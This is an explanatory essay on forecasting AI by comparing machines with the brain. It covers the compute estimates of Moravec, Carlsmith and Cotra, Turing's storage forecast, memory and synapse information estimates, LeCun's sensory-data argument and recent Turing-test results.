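# Comparing machines with biology to forecast technology: bits, operations, synapses and energy

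## How a biological quantity becomes a forecast

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec scaled up from the retina to estimate that a computer would need about ten trillion operations per second to do the work of a human brain. He then extended the historical fall in the cost of computing and predicted that a $10,000 machine would have that much power by about 2020 or 2030. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) retraces the calculation. His calculation is an early example of a large group of forecasts in which someone measures a living system and asks when engineering will match it.

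The measured quantity is a biological anchor: it sets what the machine will need. It might be the number of synapses in a brain, the power the brain draws, the information that reaches it through the senses, or all the computation that evolution got through on the way to producing it. Writers on nanotechnology have argued in the same manner from the molecular machinery of the cell. Whatever the anchor, the arithmetic has one shape:

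requirement = biological quantity × conversion factor × gap factor

The forecast date is then the date on which the supply of the required thing, projected along some trend, reaches the requirement.

The conversion factor is the number of machine units counted as equivalent to one biological unit. For example, Joseph Carlsmith, who studied the brain's computing power for the grantmaker then named Open Philanthropy, starts from 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). If each synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, the brain handles 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to imitate the effect of each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

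The gap factor covers the possibility that engineered devices do the same job better or worse than evolved ones. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his range in a 2020 draft report, usually known as "Bio Anchors", on when AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She assumed that the AI model would have to be about ten times the size of a human brain. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, explains the factor of ten as an allowance for digital brains being less efficient than real ones. Moravec had no such factor, which amounts to assuming that it equals one.

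A forecaster has to decide who will pay for the computing as well as project its supply, which looks easier because there are graphs of the trend. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that the biggest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of the figure for the human brain and would pass it in a decade. He still put humanlike machines in the 2020s, because he thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person, and that doing so would make commercial sense only when the machine cost about $1,000. Cotra combined trends in hardware prices, the efficiency of algorithms and developers' willingness to spend, according to a guide to her report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing.

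### Units

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice between equally likely options. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two floating-point numbers, which computers store in a form of scientific notation. FLOP/s means FLOP per second. A parameter is a number in a neural network whose value is set by training. A watt is one joule of energy per second, and the brain uses about 20 watts. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand.

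These quantities are of different kinds, which is easy to overlook when comparing them. FLOP/s and watts are rates. Synapses, parameters and the bits held in a memory are stocks, which can be counted at an instant. The FLOP used to train a model are a total that builds up over weeks or months. Converting a rate to a total means multiplying it by a length of time, and in a comparison with biology the choice of that time (a second of thought, a childhood, the history of animal life) can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation.

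Epoch AI estimates that training the language model Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what a human brain does. A machine running at that rate would need about 16,000 years to complete Grok 4's training. Carlsmith's figure is for runtime compute, the rate needed to operate an existing system, while Epoch AI's is for training compute, the total used to produce one. The two can differ greatly. Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), cites an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Moravec's date was for runtime hardware.

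### What a comparison can support

The least ambitious use of a living system is as an existence proof. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) presents an imaginary argument between Yudkowsky and Moravec, in which both agree that because human brains are generally intelligent, the problem of building a general intelligence must have a solution, and that someone will probably find it eventually. This reasoning does not establish when. Yudkowsky compares the situation to nuclear weapons and heavier-than-air flight, which people foresaw without predicting that they would arrive in 1945 and 1903.

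An upper bound is harder to establish than an existence proof. Carlsmith illustrates this kind of bound with a person who wants to know whether they have enough bricks to build a bridge across a river. If there is already a brick bridge, they can count its bricks; if the existing bridge is steel, they can try to estimate how many bricks would do the same job. They might be confident that 100,000 bricks are enough without knowing the minimum. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is a bound of this kind, and so is his judgement that there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain's performance requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Both rest on two assumptions that the existence proof didn't need: that the conversion factor captures everything in the brain that matters to its performance, and that the machine has the right software, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create.

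To establish a lower bound, one must show that no machine could manage with less. A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue tries this by suggesting that perhaps the only route to general intelligence in a computer is to simulate the brain neurotransmitter by neurotransmitter, which would put the requirement far above any count of signals. But a single working example cannot establish a lower bound, just as studying one bridge does not reveal the theoretical limits of bridge-building. The argument also needs the premise that evolution's design is close to the best possible, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The brain had to fit into a skull, run on the energy the body could supply, grow from a small genome and evolve without ever being redesigned from scratch. Its components are also slow. A processor can imitate a thousand slow steps running in parallel by taking a thousand quick steps in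 sequence, but slow parallel components generally cannot imitate a long sequence of quick steps.

Some low estimates are also wrongly called lower bounds. In a paper that did much to spread this style of forecast, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a range for the brain's computing power and calls its bottom end, taken from Moravec's retina calculation, a lower bound. It is only a low estimate, because the calculation doesn't rule out a program better than the vision software Moravec compared with the retina.

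A point estimate requires the two bounds to lie close together. A point estimate of a date also requires that the supply trend holds and that nothing other than the matched quantity causes a delay. Carlsmith is wary even of the first kind of estimate. He asks how many bricks would be "equivalent" to a steel bridge, and replies that the question seems ill-posed until someone says what they want to know. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends Cotra's work by giving up the point estimate of the date and keeping something closer to an upper bound. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, since by then even the largest training runs anyone can make a case for should be affordable. His argument also relies on a premise from outside biology, that four decades are probably enough to sort out everything else.

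### How errors turn into years

Suppose the supply grows by a steady number of orders of magnitude per year. The wait is then the distance still to cover, also in orders of magnitude, divided by that growth. It follows that a mistake in the requirement moves the date by

error in years = orders of magnitude of error ÷ orders of magnitude of growth per year

A quantity that doubles every 18 months grows by log₁₀(2) ÷ 1.5 = 0.301 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.20 orders of magnitude per year. A tenfold error therefore shifts the forecast by 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 years, and a thousandfold error shifts it by 15. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec described his ten trillion operations per second as equal to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. Going from one Cray 2 to ten thousand is an increase of four orders of magnitude, which would take twenty years at this pace.

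How far a mistake shifts the forecast depends on which supply is growing. The current growth rates in the last three rows below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

| Supply trend | Orders of magnitude per year | Years per tenfold error |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 24 months | 0.15 | 6.6 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 0.20 | 5 |
| Doubling every 12 months | 0.30 | 3.3 |
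| AI chip performance per dollar | 0.17 | 6 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Training compute of leading language models | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Which row applies depends on the requirement. The last row applies to an error in a training total. If the error is in the price of a machine that could perform as much computation as a brain, the row for performance per dollar applies, and there Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s spans more than twenty years.

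In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated when supercomputers would match the brain's processing power, using a high and a low figure for the brain. For the high figure, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5×10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5×10^12. If speed doubled every 12 months, supercomputers would reach the high figure in about 2015; if it doubled every 18 months, they would reach it in about 2024. Those dates fit the unrounded product. The low figure, 10^14, gave 2004 and 2008. Raising the requirement more than a thousandfold therefore delayed the date by only 11 to 16 years.

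The method appeals to people who admit they know little about the brain because, when computing power grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimate shifts the forecast relatively little. Yudkowsky has his imaginary Moravec say that two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift it by only about seven years. The real Moravec used the same rate in 1998, when he equated a hundredfold increase in computing power with "about a seven year advantage".

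Errors in the trend matter more, because they grow with the gap between current computing power and the target. Changing the doubling time alone moved Bostrom's date for his high figure by nine years. The doubling time also varies. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) has it falling from two years in the 1970s to 18 months in the 1980s and one year by the late 1990s, while Epoch AI's current figure for AI chip performance per dollar is 1.7 years. Bostrom thought Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, had little predictive force beyond about fifteen years, and both of his dates for the high figure are further out than that.

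### Three questions to ask of any comparison

The formula gives the effect on the forecast of an error in the size of the biological quantity. It can't be used to test whether that quantity is the right kind to compare with a machine, which has to be judged separately.

A comparison between a brain and a computer depends on whether the unit counts the same thing in both. Bostrom's multiplication gives a figure in bits, but he states his answer in operations. That works if one bit of neural signal corresponds to one machine operation, which he never argues for. Moravec counted in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. In replies published alongside the 1998 paper, the researcher Anders Sandberg objected that MIPS may be fine for similar programs on similar machines but might reveal little about systems as different as a brain and a computer. Moravec himself thought one should not count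 switching events in neurons at all, because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it." That seems right, but it requires knowing what the tissue is computing, and Carlsmith reports that neuroscientists mostly do not know this outside the sensory and motor periphery.

*Is the requirement stable as knowledge grows?* Yudkowsky splits the date of human-level AI into three factors: how much computing power is available, how fast people learn about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power a builder needs at each level of knowledge. The familiar graphs cover the first factor, and he says we know almost nothing about the third. Bostrom's two figures show how much the third could matter. The high figure assumes that engineers simulate every neuron, while the low one assumes that they have learned to replace a module of a thousand neurons with something that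 needs far less computing power. Both figures are for the same brain and differ only in what the engineers know. Cotra's model includes this effect by assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, so the computing power required falls as the supply rises.

*Is the matched quantity the bottleneck?* Moravec's doctoral adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that the computers of the 1970s were already sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. The economist Robin Hanson made the same point in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He noted that many AI researchers had chosen problems they believed to be limited by knowledge, and asked why progress on those should track processor speed. Moravec replied that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under current circumstances,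 and offered a toy model. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach full AI in year 20, once their machines have improved a millionfold. If half of them are fired and the rest get twice the computing power, full AI arrives in year 19. If only ten are kept and each gets a supercomputer, it arrives in year 14, provided that ten people can make all the discoveries.

Moravec did not believe that adding workers could substitute for time, since so much of the work is trial and error. Hanson argued that if adding workers had no drawback, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Hardly anyone would endorse that plan, because discoveries take time of their own, which a curve of computing power leaves out. Karnofsky concedes that Cotra's method treats computing power as the only major obstacle when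 it probably is not, since developers must also find a way to give a system enormous numbers of tries at tasks like scientific research. By Moravec's own account, several supercomputers had passed his figure of ten trillion operations per second by the early 2000s, but none was available for robotics, and nobody had a humanlike program to run on them.

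## Bits: memory, sensory input and text

People count at least four different quantities in bits, and these can differ by many orders of magnitude for the same brain. Bits can therefore mislead when used to compare a brain with a machine, even though they look like the safest unit because a yes-or-no choice is the same in tissue and silicon.

Storage capacity is the base-two logarithm of the number of states a memory can take. A wheel with three positions has a capacity of log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits. Knowledge retained is how much a person or a model can recall when tested, which may be far less than the capacity. A channel rate is the number of bits per second that a nerve or a cable can carry. Information useful for learning is the part of a signal that changes what the learner can do afterwards. A camera pointed at a blank wall can fill a hard disk with data, but a learner could get only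 the wall's colour from it.

### Turing's billion bits

The mathematician Alan Turing based a forecast on storage capacity almost forty years before Moravec's. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with about 10^9 bits of storage to play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

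Turing derived his figure of 10^9 bits loosely from estimates of the brain's storage, which ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He inclined to the lower estimates, and believed that the brain uses most of its storage for visual impressions and only a very small fraction for the higher types of thinking. He would be surprised if the imitation game required more than 10^9 bits, "at any rate against a blind man". By comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2×10^9 bits. He equated one machine bit with one brain bit, then, without giving evidence, reduced the brain's total by a factor of ten or more to exclude the parts he thought the game would not exercise.

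Turing's date did not come from a trend in hardware. He thought 10^7 bits practicable with the techniques of 1950, and he saw little need for faster machines, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He thought the problem was programming. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. That comes to 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50, or about 1.1×10^9 digits, just enough to fill the store by hand. It is unclear whether Turing got the fifty years from this sum or picked sixty workers to fit a date he already had in mind. He wanted a quicker method, and proposed writing a simple program like a child's mind and educating it.

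Computer storage reached 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, on schedule. Personal computers commonly had hard disks of that size by the early 1990s, and about that much working memory by 2000. In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988), which summarised research described below, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle had already written that a machine with human abilities might need "little more hardware than we now have". He had in mind a memory of a few hundred megabytes.

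The program was about 25 years late. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran two randomised, controlled studies, one with 126 psychology undergraduates and the other with 158 people they recruited online. In each game an interrogator spent up to five minutes exchanging messages with a human and an AI system at once, and then chose the one who seemed human. For some games the researchers told the model to adopt a persona, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They analysed 1,023 games, with these results across both studies:

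| System | Chosen as the human | Interrogators correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | 79% |

Turing's 70% standard is lenient. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, missed it by only seven points. Both newer models met it overall even without a persona, although the undergraduates correctly identified the human more than 70% of the time against each. GPT-4.5 with a persona passes under any interpretation, since interrogators chose it as the human more often than they chose the real person. One could also argue that a model met the standard earlier. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported an online test in which the best version of GPT-4 passed in 49.7%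 of games, compared with 66% for human participants.

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5, but Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, as its name indicates. At 16 bits each, a common format, they take up 6.5×10^12 bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that models of this type can retain about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would make 1.5×10^12. Turing's guess of 10^9 bits was therefore between 1,500 and 6,500 times smaller than a system that succeeded. This doesn't prove that he was wrong about the requirement, because the success of a model with 405 billion parameters doesn't rule out the success of a smaller one. At 3.6 bits each, his 10^9 bits would correspond to about 280 million parameters. Still, both totals for LLaMa fall near the middle of the range he gave for the whole brain, so he would have come closer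 to the machine that passed if he had left out the discount.

### Two estimates of a lifetime's memory

Later estimates of human memory fall both below and above the range of 10^10 to 10^15 bits. The largest estimate Merkle mentions, 10^20 bits, comes from *The Computer and the Brain*, a 1958 book by the mathematician John von Neumann.

To estimate the brain's memory capacity, von Neumann assumed that a sensory receptor accepts about 14 distinct yes-or-no impressions per second and that each of the brain's 10^10 nerve cells could count as a receptor. Together they would take in 1.4×10^11 bits per second, or 2.8×10^20 bits over a lifetime of sixty years (about 2×10^9 seconds). He also assumed that the nervous system never truly erases anything, so the memory must have room for all of these bits.

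The psychologist Thomas Landauer (not Rolf Landauer, the physicist known for the minimum heat released by erasing a bit) instead estimated memory from how much people retained in experiments. In 1986 he reviewed studies in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. The experimenters tested what people remembered minutes or days later, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions that could detect even a vague memory. Many of the experiments also tested people who had never seen or heard the material, which let Landauer subtract what an intelligent person would get right by guessing. He converted the difference into bits and divided by the time spent studying. The result was close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material, or somewhat over 10^9 bits in a lifetime.

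The two results differ by about eleven orders of magnitude. Both methods multiply a rate by roughly a lifetime, so nearly all of the difference comes from the rates: 1.4×10^11 bits per second for von Neumann and 2 for Landauer. Von Neumann counted signals arriving at cells and converted them into an estimate of memory by assuming that none is lost and that no two cells carry the same information. Landauer counted only the information that a test could recover. Merkle judged the larger number almost certainly too high and preferred Landauer's. He argued that the brain is highly redundant and that nobody understands it well enough to infer its memory from its parts.

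Landauer's figure is much the better of the two as an estimate of retained knowledge. Merkle also took it as a sign that a machine with human skills might need only slightly better hardware. But, as Merkle acknowledged, the experiments did not measure working memory size or skills such as riding a bicycle. They also took for granted the abilities a person needs to take the test. Someone who recognises a photograph after two days has kept a few bits about it, but also has a visual system that can tell one photograph from another, and the score does not count the bits in that system. Landauer (1988) made this distinction in the title of *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

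### Bits per synapse and bits per parameter

Another way to estimate storage is to multiply the number of synapses by the number of bits in each. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues made the best-known measurement of bits per synapse in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015). They examined brain tissue from three adult rats under an electron microscope and looked for places where one nerve fibre formed two synapses with the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in such a pair have received the same signals, so if experience sets a synapse's strength, the two should match. A synapse's strength is closely related to the size of the bulb it sits on. In the 17 pairs they compared, the two bulbs were almost equal in size, with a typical variation of 8.3%.

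Across the whole sample, bulb volumes ranged over a factor of 60. The number of bits follows from asking how many sizes fit into that range while remaining distinguishable. If an observer must be able to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, each has to be about 17% larger than the last, so

number of sizes = ln(60) ÷ ln(1.17) ≈ 26, and log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits

A later study, *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, used a different statistical method and found between 1.9 and 3.4 bits per synapse. If human synapses resemble those in a rat's hippocampus, the earlier figure of 4.7 bits per synapse and Carlsmith's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would give roughly 5×10^14 to 5×10^15 bits for a human brain.

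To measure the memory capacity of artificial networks, Morris and colleagues trained small language models on random strings. These strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored information about them. The researchers calculated how many bits each trained model would save in encoding its training data. As they added data, the saving grew and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.5 bits per parameter for models that used 16-bit numbers and 3.8 for models that used 32-bit numbers, so doubling the bits used to store each parameter increased capacity only slightly.

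This figure also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure but had models memorise random labels, and found a capacity of only about 0.78 bits per parameter. The models in the main capacity table of Morris and colleagues have at most 7 million parameters, so applying 3.6 bits per parameter to LLaMa's 405 billion, as above, is a long extrapolation.

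The figures of 4.7 bits per synapse and 3.6 bits per parameter measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show that a synapse is worth 1.3 parameters. The first comes from counting the states an observer can distinguish through a microscope, while the second is how much information experimenters recovered from a working model's predictions. Bartol and colleagues note that in the brain, a single incoming spike cannot reveal a synapse's strength because transmission is so unreliable. They calculate that averaging out the noise could take anywhere from a few seconds to more than twenty minutes. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* explains that counting a synapse's states gives only an upper bound, which an ideal observer could reach, whereas a network has to store and retrieve information through its own activity.

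Comparing like with like greatly changes how many parameters a synapse is worth. Measured by the number of states each can take, a synapse holds 4.7 bits and a parameter stored in a computer holds 16, so a synapse is worth about 0.3 parameters. For information recovered, the nearest human equivalent is Landauer's 10^9 bits. Spread over 10^14 synapses, that is a hundred-thousandth of a bit each, which makes a synapse worth about three millionths of a parameter. This second comparison is still not fair, because Morris and colleagues filled their models until they could hold no more, and nobody knows whether a lifetime fills a brain.

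### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has used bits to argue that language models learn from the wrong kind of data. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), he estimates that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes per second, so a four-year-old has received about 10^15 bytes. That is fifty times the roughly 2×10^13 bytes of text used to train a large language model, which would take a person 170,000 years to read.

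In a later version of LeCun's comparison, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, the child's visual input no longer exceeds the text on the internet, and he puts both at about 10^14 bytes. His estimate for the text has risen fivefold, and his estimate for the optic nerve's data rate has fallen twentyfold, to the one megabyte per second quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*. He still concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

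The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister find it striking how little of people's sensory input affects what they do. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A good typist, for example, types two five-character words per second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. A champion who memorises a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds takes in 226 bits (one of 52! possible orders), or about 18 bits per second. Their other examples range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 50 for recognising objects.

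By comparison, they estimate that the light-sensitive cones of one eye can transmit 1.6 gigabits per second, and the optic nerve 100 megabits per second at most. Multiplying each rate by LeCun's figure of 16,000 waking hours gives the following totals.

| Quantity | Rate | Total by age four | Relative to 10^14 bytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye | 1.6 gigabits/s | 1.2×10^16 bytes | 120 times as much |
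| Optic nerve, LeCun in 2024 | 20 megabytes/s | 1.2×10^15 bytes | 12 times as much |
| Optic nerve, Zheng and Meister's ceiling | 100 megabits/s | 7×10^14 bytes | 7 times as much |
| Optic nerve, LeCun later | 1 megabyte/s | 6×10^13 bytes | about half as much |
| Behaviour | 10 bits/s | 7×10^7 bytes | less than a millionth |
| Memory, Landauer | 2 bits/s | 1.4×10^7 bytes | about a seven-millionth |

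Text is also redundant, though much less so than video. At one bit per character, 10^14 bytes of English contains about 10^14 bits of information. A child's behaviour over 16,000 hours contains about 6×10^8 bits. A small child has therefore received about as much raw data as the largest language model, or up to a hundred times more, but the model has received over a hundred thousand times more bits that make a difference to anyone's behaviour.

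Neither count measures information useful for learning. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10 bits per second is the rate at which a person settles what the outcome of a task will be, so it counts which key a person presses but not how hard. A child watching a ball roll under a sofa isn't performing a task but may still be learning something. Zheng and Meister reply that such learning involves very few bits. They cite experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, so that the edges they saw covered about 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180. A visual system that adapted perfectly to this would have learned log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits. That calculation is fair for the orientation of edges but much less convincing for faces, tools and the layout of a house, which take far more than one average to describe.

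A worse problem with the raw count is that LeCun's own research programme aims at systems that ignore most of the visual signal. According to The Next Web, he reasons that a model that tries to predict every pixel of the next video frame produces a blur, so it should predict an abstract summary and discard the detail it cannot predict. If most of the bytes are such detail, their number is a poor guide to how much a child has learned from them. A forum post checking his figures, *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, suggests that the real information content is probably orders of magnitude lower.

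Blind children are a natural test, since they learn to talk and reason without any of these visual bytes. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun answers that touch takes the place of sight for them. In 1950, Turing cited a harder case, Helen Keller, who was both deaf and blind, as evidence that education is possible whenever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. LeCun may well be right that text leaves out much of what people know about the physical world, but counting bytes does little to support this, because the claim is about what the data contain.

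### Words heard and tokens read

A narrower comparison covers only language. *AI Learning Efficiency* gives a deliberately high estimate of 105 million words heard by a child by the age of four, assuming 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. The essay suggests that the true figure is probably ten to a hundred times smaller. Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Morris and colleagues cite a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion of them. That is at least about 140,000 times the number of words the child heard, and perhaps ten million times.

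Children learn a language from 100 million words or fewer. They also have a genome shaped by evolution, several senses, and adults who answer their questions, so their example doesn't show that 100 million words of text would be enough without these. Researchers are testing how much a model can learn from text alone in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that limits training data to about as many words as a child hears.

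The 15 trillion tokens are not a known minimum. Developers use that much text because it is available and improves the result, and they have had little reason to find out how little would be enough. The model and the child also end up knowing different things. A four-year-old cannot write software or summarise a legal judgment, and an unknown share of the tokens goes towards abilities and facts that no child has. The gap between the two did not prevent LLaMa-3.1-405B from doing about as well as human witnesses in the imitation game.

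Memory may explain part of the gap. At about four characters per token and one bit per character, 15 trillion tokens contain about 6×10^13 bits, roughly 2,000 times what an 8-billion-parameter model can store at 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise their training text until they run out of room, then begin to learn general patterns instead. A child hears at most about 5×10^8 bits of speech in four years and has at least 10^14 synapses to store them in. A lack of space therefore can't explain why children generalise, and they probably do it so early because of something that current training methods don't reproduce.

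If so, the difference should matter most where data are too scarce to make up for inefficient learning. LeCun's favourite counterexamples, domestic robots and fully self-driving cars, fit that description better than chatbot tasks do. But we can't infer from the size of the gap when a better method will appear, or whether developers will first find a cheap way to produce the missing data.

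## Operations per second: how much computing the brain does

A computer needs speed as well as storage, and most brain-based forecasts of AI have compared speeds, usually in FLOP/s.

Neurons don't add or multiply floating-point numbers, so the brain has no FLOP/s in the sense that a chip does. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, such as reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing a competent review of it within a week.

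He shows the difference by studying a chip the way neuroscientists have to study a brain. The V100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI when he was writing, has about 2×10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might assume one operation per transistor per tick and estimate 2×10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Still, a machine that did perform 2×10^19 FLOP/s would certainly be more than enough to do the V100's work.

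### Counting signals

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computation it would take to model the signals that neurons send each other. He makes separate estimates for the signals arriving at synapses and for the process that determines whether each neuron fires.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
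| FLOP per signal | 1 | 100 |
| **FLOP/s for signals at synapses** | **10^13** | **10^17** |
| Neurons | 10^11 | 10^11 |
| FLOP/s per neuron for firing decisions | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| **FLOP/s for firing decisions** | **10^13** | **10^17** |

The signal rate is much lower than in older estimates. Bostrom used 100 signals per second, and at one per second his high estimate would fall from 10^17 to about 10^15. The best evidence for a low rate comes from the brain's energy supply. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons fired 1.8 times per second on average, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. At 13 times per second, they would use more than the whole body does.

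The conversion factor accounts for two of the four orders of magnitude in the range. When a signal reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer can imitate that with one addition, which gives the low figure of one FLOP. But the effect also rises and decays over some milliseconds as channels in the cell membrane open and close, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith rounds up to 100 to cover anything else the simple model omits. He adds up to another 100 FLOP per signal for learning, which doesn't change the total's order of magnitude.

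The estimate for processing inside neurons depends on which model of a neuron is good enough. A simple threshold function, recalculated every hundredth of a second, needs about 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, needs about 120 FLOP for each tenth of a millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOP/s. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that more than necessary.

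Both halves of the table come to 10^13 to 10^17, but their agreement is not independent confirmation. He started from one FLOP per signal and then looked at what a margin of one or two orders of magnitude would cover.

Carlsmith's estimate also assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no signal is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of a millisecond, this takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update, which is at or above the top of his range.

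He adds nothing for the brain's other means of signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells and the activity of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Most of these are slower or less precise than signals at synapses. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but one estimate suggests that each uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron, so they probably don't do most of the computing.

Nobody has confirmed any of this by building a model of a nervous system that behaves like the original. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had produced a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of conditions. Researchers lacked measurements of what the worm's neurons do, which seemed to be a bigger obstacle than a shortage of FLOP/s. They know far less about a human brain.

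### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec tried to avoid this ignorance by starting from a piece of nervous tissue whose job people thought they understood. The retina sends its output to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. He took each fibre to report on one patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement, and reckoned that the retina processes about ten images per second. That makes ten million detections per second. In his experience, a robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so

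1,000,000 fibres × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which brought him to 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

His 1988 figure was 10^13, which implies a scaling factor of 10,000 instead of 100,000 if the retina performs 10^9. The brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, and 10,000 is midway between the two in orders of magnitude. The change therefore comes from comparing the two tissues differently, not from a new discovery about what the brain does.

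Moravec and Sandberg disagreed about how to scale an estimate for the retina up to the whole brain. Moravec favoured comparing volumes because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg replied that the retina and the brain have different structures and constraints, and preferred to compare neuron counts. Carlsmith collects scaling factors based on mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, which range from 10^3 to 10^6. Applied to the same estimate for the retina, these factors give 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the brain.

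Moravec used chess to check his estimate. He rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as equivalent to a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, or 3 x 10^12 instructions per second. This is about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with that efficiency. The check is very weak because he had no separate measurement of the efficiency. If the brain performed 10^13 instructions per second, the efficiency would have to be 30%, and if it performed 10^15, 0.3%, and neither seems absurd.

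A better objection to Moravec's estimate is that the retina does more than he allowed for. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, adapts to huge changes in brightness and suppresses vision while the eye jumps between points. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the firing of the retina's output cells, and Carlsmith calculates how much computing two of these models need. One, trained on salamander cells, needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, and the other, trained on primate cells, about 10^8. Moravec had allowed 1,000 instructions per second per cell. Scaling the networks' figures up to the whole retina and then to the brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

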